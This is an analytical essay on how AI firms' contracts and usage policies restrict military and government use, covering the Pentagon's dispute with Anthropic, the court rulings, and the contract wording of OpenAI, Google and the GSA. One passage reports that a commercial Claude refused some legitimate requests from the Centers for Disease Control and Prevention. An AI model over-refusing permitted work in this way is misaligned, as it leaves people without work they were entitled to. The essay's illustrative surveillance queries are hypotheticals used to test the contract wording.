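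### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's most persuasive argument is that an elected government should decide how the country fights. A person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Michael had argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say. Voters can remove a president and Congress can forbid a weapon, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Someone who likes both of Anthropic's restrictions might still object to letting a supplier set them, because another supplier could use the same freedom to stop the army from defending an ally that its directors disliked.

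Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that sells with conditions is, on this view, not governing anyone, because the customer can refuse and buy elsewhere. This is less convincing when the product is hard to replace. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, reports that defence leaders had realized with alarm how indispensable Anthropic was and what losing access would mean.

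The Pentagon also argued that the law already limits how it can use AI. The Constitution, statutes and the laws of war bind its staff whatever a contract says, and if they are too weak, Congress can strengthen them for every supplier at once, which a private contract can't do. But the executive branch often decides for itself what the law permits, sometimes in secret, and Congress has been slow to act on the government's purchases of data.

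The last argument is about operational risk. In his memo supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had raised the risk by demanding terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". A commander who relies on a system needs to know it will be available, and a dispute over the meaning of "autonomous" during a battle could get people killed. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on this ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that uncertainty arises whenever the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

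The memo went further and claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) may describe the same exchange. It reports that in early December, Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States outraged Michael.

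Anthropic denies asking for an approval role, and Lin found no evidence that it sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, it shows how an offer of flexibility can backfire. A supplier that must grant an exception by telephone has something very close to a veto, even if it intends to say yes. Writing an exception for missile defence into the contract would have removed the need for a call.

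Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. The incident turned out to be a remark by an unnamed executive to another contractor. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

### Two courts on the price of refusing

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under a 2010 procurement law, along with challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The challenge to the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

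On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had misused the 2010 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's behaviour contradicted this, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and Michael was still exchanging drafts with the company after the designation.

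Lin found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Once the Pentagon had deployed a version of Claude, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off, so it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce the policy technologically.

These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company with no access to a system can hardly sabotage it during a war. They also show that the restriction relied on officials and contractors keeping their word, which weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto. If officials had used Claude to trace the movements of a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, however carefully it had defined "mass surveillance". The restriction still had some value, because government lawyers do stop people from breaking contracts, and this gave the Pentagon a reason to want it removed.

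The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, ruling two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by the 2018 act. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

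That definition is also loosely drafted. It covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts, and that Congress had Russian and Chinese suppliers in mind. But "otherwise manipulate" could cover more than sabotage if a court reads it on its own. An open-ended phrase like this can expand a government's power as well as weaken a limit on it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower purpose.

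Both courts would let the Pentagon refuse a supplier's restriction and buy from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed. Under Lin's ruling, a company that insists on a restriction and publicly explains why risks losing the contract, but the government may not also punish it for speaking. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also treat the company as a security risk and keep its products out of other defence contractors' work.

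Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. Hegseth's original announcement barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Justice Department has since narrowed that ban, telling Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Even so, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might get them excluded.

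On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the designation under the 2018 act stands despite Lin's decision.

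### Google's agreement

By late February, press reports said that two other suppliers, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted the Pentagon's terms, although OpenAI's contract has its own wording on surveillance and weapons. Google, whose AI principles had once ruled out work on weapons, did the same in April.

Google's agreement reportedly allows the Pentagon to use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Under its terms, the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons. A press officer could call these terms red lines, and many readers would mistake them for a ban.

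The first half of the phrase describes the product and imposes no duty on the customer. If a toaster's manual says the toaster is not intended for outdoor use, someone who uses it in the garden may lose the warranty but has broken no promise. The words may therefore protect Google from blame more than they restrict the Pentagon. "Should not" comes closer to a ban, but "should" usually expresses advice, and contract drafters normally write "shall not" or "must not" to create a duty. In the invented contract between a company and a ministry, "The system shall not be used for mass surveillance" was a broad promise. Changing "shall" to "should" would have turned it into a recommendation, even without the other amendments.

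A judge might still treat "should not" as binding if the rest of the agreement suggested that the parties meant it that way. The rest of Google's agreement suggests they did not, since it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the Pentagon used the system in a way that Google had advised against, Google would have to show that the use was illegal, just as it would without the wording.

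Google also agreed to help the government adjust the system's safety filters, which can block a use even if the contract allows it. The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask for this, because filters that block disease research along with bioweapons work get in the way of legitimate customers. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to fix this. But Google's promise is most useful to the Pentagon when the filters block something that the contract only advises against.

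Google has a reasonable argument for signing, even though its wording is not a restriction. An uneasy official can cite a written statement that the system should not be used for certain purposes, and Google can point to it when complaining privately. Anthropic lost the contract because it insisted on an actual ban, so the Pentagon now works under other companies' terms.

### The General Services Administration's clause

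The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, brought the argument to civilian agencies. It had removed Anthropic's models from its AI service on the day of Trump's order. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause for AI systems that would give the government a licence to use them for any lawful purpose and would take precedence over the supplier's terms.

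Those two provisions work together like the annex and the precedence clause in the invented ministry contract. The licence conflicts with any ban on a lawful use, and the precedence clause resolves the conflict in the government's favour. The supplier's usage policy could stay on its website unchanged but no longer bind federal customers.

The GSA published a revised draft in June and took comments until 3 August (Edwards, 2026, *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*). Contractors thought it better than the March version but wanted more changes (Robles, 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected, with complaints about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the government's "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns,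 comments show*).

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing rules before it has finished writing a formal new rule, so the wording could still change. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains the text. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply when a contractor uses such a model only in its internal systems.

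The final version kept the precedence provision. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, including "click-wrap" terms that a user accepts by pressing a button. There is good reason for this, since a clerk should not be able to change the government's contract by clicking "I agree" to open a chatbot. But the provision treats a restriction that a company considers a red line the same way as boilerplate. A supplier that wants to keep a restriction has to get the government to agree to it in the negotiated contract and make sure that no other term prevails over it.

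The clause also defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing in private. Agencies have an obvious interest in keeping these records from their suppliers, particularly in law enforcement. A supplier would need the same records to find out whether an agency was breaking a usage restriction.

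## OpenAI's Pentagon contract, clause by clause

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth said Anthropic would be designated a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. These sounded like the two restrictions over which Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business.

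In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI published only two paragraphs of the original contract and two sentences of an amendment announced on 2 March. When someone on X asked for more, Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Any reading of the published sentences is provisional, because an unpublished definition or precedence clause could change their meaning.

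### The published wording

In the February text, an any-lawful-use clause comes before the limits. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

| Subject | Published wording |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (February) | The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
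| Other high-stakes decisions (February) | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |
| Surveillance (February) | The system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", with the qualifier "as consistent with these authorities" |
| Domestic law enforcement (February) | No use "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law" |
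| Surveillance (March) | "Consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance"; the ban protects "U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Purchased data (March) | "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and this extends to "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |

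"These authorities" include the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own directives. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the armed forces as police.

OpenAI also announced three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The red lines have no exceptions, but each February clause depends on some other law or policy. If no law or policy requires a human to approve social credit scores, for example, the contract lets the system assign them.

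Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, suggests that this difference is why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms right after rejecting Anthropic's.

### The February surveillance terms

The contract's limit on "unconstrained monitoring" may not rule out mass surveillance, although OpenAI presented it as a ban and many readers would take it as one. Nearly every government programme has some constraint. Even the NSA's nationwide phone records programme restricted analysts' searches. EFF, a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Suppose a supervisor approves a search on condition that the results are deleted in 90 days, and an analyst then tells the system to "rank everyone in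 Oregon by how often they read anti-war websites". The contract allows this query if any constraint is enough, but forbids it if monitoring is unconstrained whenever it covers people nobody suspects of anything.

The words "private information" created a larger gap. Axios' *Scoop* points out that they would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs". The Pentagon already treats anything the public can buy as publicly available, so its lawyers could argue that such data is not private. The wording would then allow the query "summarize what this American bought last year" on card records from a broker. It would forbid that query if information counts as private because of what it reveals about someone, even if a broker sells it.

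OpenAI may have misunderstood the law on this point. Asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that it "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept calls this false, citing a declassified 2022 report on the government's purchases of such data. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand their contract differently. In *Joyner v. Adams*, the case about the unbuilt lot, the outcome depended on what each side knew about the other's meaning. OpenAI would struggle to claim it had no reason to know about purchases the government had publicly acknowledged.

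The awkward phrase "as consistent with these authorities" could make the whole clause redundant, because the clause can be read as banning only the monitoring that the cited laws already forbid. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic (*OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying*, 2026) that citing particular statutes does not change the agreed prohibition. On that reading, the clause bans unconstrained monitoring and the cited laws apply as well. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought the original wording essentially meant "all lawful use", and Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, described the contract in the same terms.

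The two readings may differ on a query such as "summarize everything the sister in Ohio wrote to the broker in Istanbul". An agency that had lawfully acquired the broker's messages under Section 702 could search them for her name without a warrant. The contract also allows this under Bullock's reading, but it may not under OpenAI's. Bullock's reading fits the text better because the phrase follows a list of laws in a contract that starts by allowing all lawful purposes.

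### What the amendment fixed

OpenAI's employees and users objected to the deal, and Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to rework it. Altman admitted that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The two sides had not yet signed the new wording when Axios reported it.

The amendment closed two of the February gaps. It kept the February clause on "unconstrained monitoring" and added a general ban on "domestic surveillance", so a supervisor's approval alone no longer makes a search acceptable. It also explicitly covers data bought from brokers. This was a substantial concession, since by Amodei's account the Pentagon had asked Anthropic only days earlier to delete a clause on bulk data. Legal experts told The Atlantic that the new text was meaningfully different and at least implied restrictions beyond existing law. Bullock also thought the surveillance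 wording had improved significantly.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called the changes "vaporous things that seem good". His main complaint is that the key terms have no definitions. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but readers can easily check his complaint against the published text. OpenAI did not provide definitions when The Atlantic asked for them.

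The opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", is ambiguous in the same way as "as consistent with these authorities". Tillipman notes that it could limit the ban or reinforce it. She thinks the structure of the agreement supports the reading that leaves interpretation to the Pentagon.

### The words the amendment added

"Intentionally" is the same mental-state qualifier that Congress used in Section 702. Suppose an analyst asks the system to "map this foreign arms dealer's contacts, and their contacts, and profile everyone on the map", and the map includes 3,000 Americans. The Pentagon could say that it intended to investigate the dealer and that the profiles of Americans were incidental. Tillipman warns that the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to cover foreseeable by-products like these profiles. A former Pentagon official told The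 Intercept that the word was "the get out of jail free card".

In its own summary of the amendment, OpenAI leaves out "intentionally" and says its tools will not be used for domestic surveillance of US persons. There is a legal argument for reading the amendment almost that broadly, because American tort law generally treats a result as intended if the actor knew it was substantially certain to follow, and the analyst knew the map would include Americans. "Intentionally" does protect the department from a breach over one mistyped name, but "knowingly" would have done that too, and it would have covered the 3,000 profiles much more clearly.

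The second sentence repeats the problem with "deliberate", which matters most when an agency buys data in bulk. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans. An analyst might ask the system to "flag unusual travel by anyone using this app". The analyst would be deliberately running a search that was bound to cover Americans, and a reader who takes OpenAI's assurances at face value would expect the contract to forbid it. On a narrow reading, however, this is not deliberate monitoring of Americans, because the analyst is looking for suspicious travellers anywhere in the world.

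"Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" may not cover analyzing data. Laperruque explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting communications, so even a deliberate search for an American in its databases doesn't qualify. Carson doubts that the Pentagon would call compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" might also require watching someone over time. Together, these readings would allow a one-off query such as "which phones at Saturday's protest in Phoenix were also at the one in Tucson in March?"

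The protective reading is stronger here than for the other terms. The sentence covers the "procurement or use" of purchased information, and "use" would add almost nothing if the sentence covered only collection. Judges prefer readings that give every term some effect, so OpenAI would have a good argument that the Phoenix query breaks the contract.

The phrase "personal or identifiable information" could exclude records without names. Brokers often label location data with a device number, and The Atlantic notes that much commercial data may not count as personal or identifiable. If the phrase covers only records that already carry a name or address, the contract allows a query asking where device 4471 is at night and on weekdays. But a home and a workplace are usually enough to identify someone. The text uses "identifiable", not "identified", which favours the broader meaning, particularly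 when an AI system can identify someone in seconds.

The amendment also states what "the Department understands" the ban to cover, instead of saying "this limitation prohibits". A Pentagon lawyer could later write a memo saying that the department now understands the ban differently, and that scoring people is not monitoring them. An analyst could then ask the system to "score everyone in this browsing dataset for likely hostility to troops in their city". OpenAI treats the amendment's sentence as a binding clarification, and a judge might well agree, since it records what the Pentagon took the ban to mean when the parties made the deal. The memo would be weak evidence in court, but the analyst could rely on it until someone sued.

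The protected group, "U.S. persons and nationals," probably excludes many immigrants, including foreign students and people in the country illegally. OpenAI did not answer The Atlantic's question about them.

### The promise about intelligence agencies

OpenAI said the Pentagon had also "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. The promise matters because those agencies have the largest collections of data and the broadest surveillance powers. But it does not appear in the two published sentences of the amendment. Carson doubted that it was in the contract at all, partly because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran.

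If the promise is in the contract, its value depends on how the text defines an intelligence agency. Laperruque asks whether the NSA could use the system through a joint task force, or ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it. A related problem is that US law generally governs military operations under Title 10 and intelligence work under Title 50. Mulligan reportedly told a colleague that the contract did not cover Title 50 work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, points out that the Defense Intelligence Agency works under both titles, so it might analyze purchased data under Title 10.

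### The autonomous weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Under *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the people who command and operate an autonomous weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and the weapon must undergo rigorous testing under realistic conditions.

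A commander can exercise "human judgment" without keeping "human control", by choosing a weapon, an area and a type of target, then letting the weapon find and attack the targets hours later. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and it regulates such weapons without banning them. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. If no law or policy requires human control, the contract's ban never applies.

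Suppose an officer tells OpenAI's system to "match these forty drones to trucks of this type in the valley and order the strikes". Under the narrow reading that The Atlantic's experts feared, the contract allows this as long as a commander has judged the operation appropriate. OpenAI says its models cannot power autonomous weapons at all, which would rule out the order.

A defence official gave OpenAI some support in June, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If that were the department's policy, the clause would forbid the valley strikes. But the directive's published wording is looser than that, and a lawyer defending the strikes would cite it. A person in the loop may also do very little. Laperruque mentions Lavender, an Israeli targeting system whose operators spent less than a minute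 on each AI-generated target.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* exempts some uses, including autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require human judgment over an AI system that chooses and attacks computer networks.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the 3 September deadline. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had written to Hegseth in June about the danger of shortening tests or reducing the role of human judgment. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

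Congress could make human control a legal requirement, which would give the contract's ban something to apply to. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it takes from the directive and does not define. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

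### Whether the laws are fixed

OpenAI's defence of the deal relies on much more than the clauses. The company argues that the contract locks in the relevant laws as they stood at signing, that its models run only in the cloud, that it controls their safety systems and has staff in the loop, and that it can terminate the contract.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits. Otherwise the Pentagon could loosen limits that the contract incorporates by reference, since it writes many of the policies itself. But the published text gives a date only for Directive 3000.09, in the sentence about testing weapons. The ban on directing weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. A judge might infer that the parties knew how to specify a version and chose not to for the other policies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy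 & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the policies from changing.

An unpublished clause may settle this in OpenAI's favour by tying the contract to the law as it stands now. The limits would then survive if, say, Trump rewrote Executive Order 12333. But the government could still reinterpret the law's wording, as the phone records programme showed, and the contract would keep the law's existing gaps, including the one for purchased data.

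### Cloud-only deployment

OpenAI will run its models on cloud servers and not on "edge" devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and that its models therefore cannot power one. The restriction does rule out a drone that loses its radio link and keeps searching for targets with an onboard copy of OpenAI's model.

The cloud-only rule doesn't prevent a model in a data centre from choosing targets and sending orders to drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software coordinating many weapons can itself "select and engage" in the directive's sense, and recommends that the Pentagon update its definition to cover such software. The valley strikes would work this way. OpenAI's red line forbids its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, which is a good description of what the software would do, so the cloud-only rule doesn't fully enforce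 the company's promise.

Running the models in the cloud makes it easier for OpenAI to see how people use them. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts once Claude was deployed. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

### The safety stack and the staff

A "safety stack" is the set of technical controls around a model, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests or answers and can block them. Unlike the contract, these controls can stop a forbidden query before anyone sees the answer. Tillipman thinks they may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. OpenAI also promised that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop".

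OpenAI presented this as an advantage over rivals that relied mainly on usage policies. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi disputes the comparison with Anthropic, saying that Claude Gov also had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. Lin's finding about prompts casts doubt on whether the engineers could do this, but the classifiers could have worked on the Pentagon's network without Anthropic seeing anything.

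Classifiers also have trouble with context. The request "which of these devices appear in both lists?" looks harmless because it doesn't mention that the lists come from two protests. An engineer who knew about the project might notice the problem, but the Pentagon employs more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. OpenAI has not explained how its staff would oversee the Pentagon's use of the system.

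Suppose a classifier blocks the Phoenix query, and the Pentagon insists that the query is lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it has published no contract term that grants this. It could point to the opening sentence, which allows use consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon could answer that these are its own protocols, and that a filter OpenAI updated last week is not well established. The Pentagon's own protocols may offer limited protection. In October a congressional watchdog found that the department's AI projects did not always closely follow its own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

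The published text doesn't settle which term prevails, but government policy favours the Pentagon. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Trump went further in a June memorandum, instructing agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on. Agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

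Trump's order is also ambiguous. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" follows "materially modify" and might apply to the whole list or only to modifications. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI can argue that the Pentagon approved the safety stack when it signed the contract. If it applies only to modifications, a classifier that blocks a lawful request could count as preventing use, even with approval. OpenAI could also argue that refusing one query does not prevent use of the system.

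Altman does not seem to expect to win many of these disputes. According to Tillipman, Altman told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped the government would work with OpenAI for the quality of its models "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

### Termination

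If the Pentagon breaks the contract, OpenAI says, "As with any contract, we could terminate it". But under the standard federal purchasing rules, the government can end a contract for its own convenience, while a contractor with a complaint must usually keep working and seek money later. If OpenAI cut off the service during a dispute, it could itself be in breach.

OpenAI may have better terms than an ordinary contractor. Press reports suggest that the Pentagon's AI agreements are often "other transactions", contracts outside the standard rules in which the parties negotiate their own terms on disputes and termination. OpenAI has not said which type it signed. If it negotiated a right to leave at once, it could act much faster.

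Even then, the company would have to discover the forbidden use and be willing to withdraw its technology entirely. The Pentagon might also resist. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Ending the contract after a breach also would not undo a search the Pentagon had already run, so OpenAI's right to terminate is most useful as a threat beforehand.

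## Terms of service, company principles and model licences

Most customers accept an AI company's terms of service and acceptable use policy without negotiation when they open an account or sign an order form. The company writes the restrictions, interprets them and can usually replace them, and a customer who dislikes them can only stop using the service.

In a classified contract, the Pentagon benefits from vague wording because it decides from day to day what "unconstrained monitoring" means. Under ordinary terms of service, the supplier benefits because it interprets the terms and can suspend an account without going to court. Microsoft's published code of conduct for AI services says violators may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion". Courts read ambiguous terms against the drafter, and that rule has more force for terms of service than for a negotiated contract, but few customers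 will sue over a cancelled subscription.

A company can also give up some of its power to rewrite its terms. Microsoft promises in its published licensing terms that the terms in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription won't change until the subscription ends. But those terms incorporate the code of conduct by reference. The code "may be updated from time to time", and customers are responsible for following the latest version.

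The people a restriction protects usually have no say in it. Someone whose phone calls end up on a cloud server has no contract with the server's owner, so they normally can't enforce the owner's ban on surveillance or object if the owner removes it. Outsiders also know little about enforcement. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counted 127 distinct restrictions in the policies of 30 AI developers and found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them.

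### How OpenAI and Google rewrote their limits

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had not announced that it was dropping the military ban. The Intercept revealed the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI said it had rewritten the page to make it clearer and more readable.

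Suppose an army officer asks ChatGPT to schedule fuel deliveries for a tank brigade. The old policy forbade military activity as a category, so it is most naturally read as banning this request. The new policy probably allows it, because a fuel schedule is not a weapon and injures nobody by itself. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as its work didn't directly involve weapons. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

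The old wording caused a real problem for OpenAI. The company was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was unclear whether such projects were allowed under the word "military". The word describes a kind of customer more than a kind of harm, so it could also have covered writing discharge letters at an army hospital. OpenAI could have solved this by adding an exception for cybersecurity and medical work, but it deleted the whole category. Two years later, it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

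It is hard to know how much protection the old ban gave. In 2023 OpenAI refused to say whether it would enforce the ban, and some US military staff already seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

Google's limits were public promises rather than terms agreed with a customer. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that included a list of applications it would not pursue. The ban, quoted in a letter from Senator Markey's office, covered weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them.

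The ban's scope depended on the phrase "principal purpose or implementation". A missile guidance system is for injuring people, so the ban clearly covered it. An image-recognition service that sorts holiday photographs for millions of customers has a different principal purpose, even if one of those customers is an air force looking for trucks to bomb. "Implementation" might have covered the air force's version if each customer's use counted separately. But if "principal" also applies to "implementation", Google could argue that the service's principal implementation was sorting holiday photographs. The more general a technology is, the less such a definition restricts it, and large AI models are very general.

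Google's other promises were also loose. One ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", a test that is hard to apply when most governments spy. Another let Google proceed with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of things it would not build, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). In the replacement, quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with "user goals", social responsibility, and generally recognized standards of human rights and international law. A critic could check a product against the old list, but the new text describes procedures, and Google decides which are appropriate. It also puts the user's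 goals alongside human rights without saying which prevails, even though the user may be an air force whose goals include bombing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

Senior Google leaders James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google also argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. These are defensible reasons for doing some military work, but they don't explain why Google needed to drop every specific limit, including the one on surveillance.

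No outsider could enforce the principles, so they depended largely on pressure from Google's staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that this pressure has weakened. Thousands signed the petition against Maven, but an open letter against Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement had about a thousand signatures. A former employee told Nolan that layoffs had reduced workers' leverage and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize.

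### The Nimbus contract

A large enough customer can replace the standard terms with its own. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Google's standard cloud terms forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or can cause death or serious injury. Google told reporters that the ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy".

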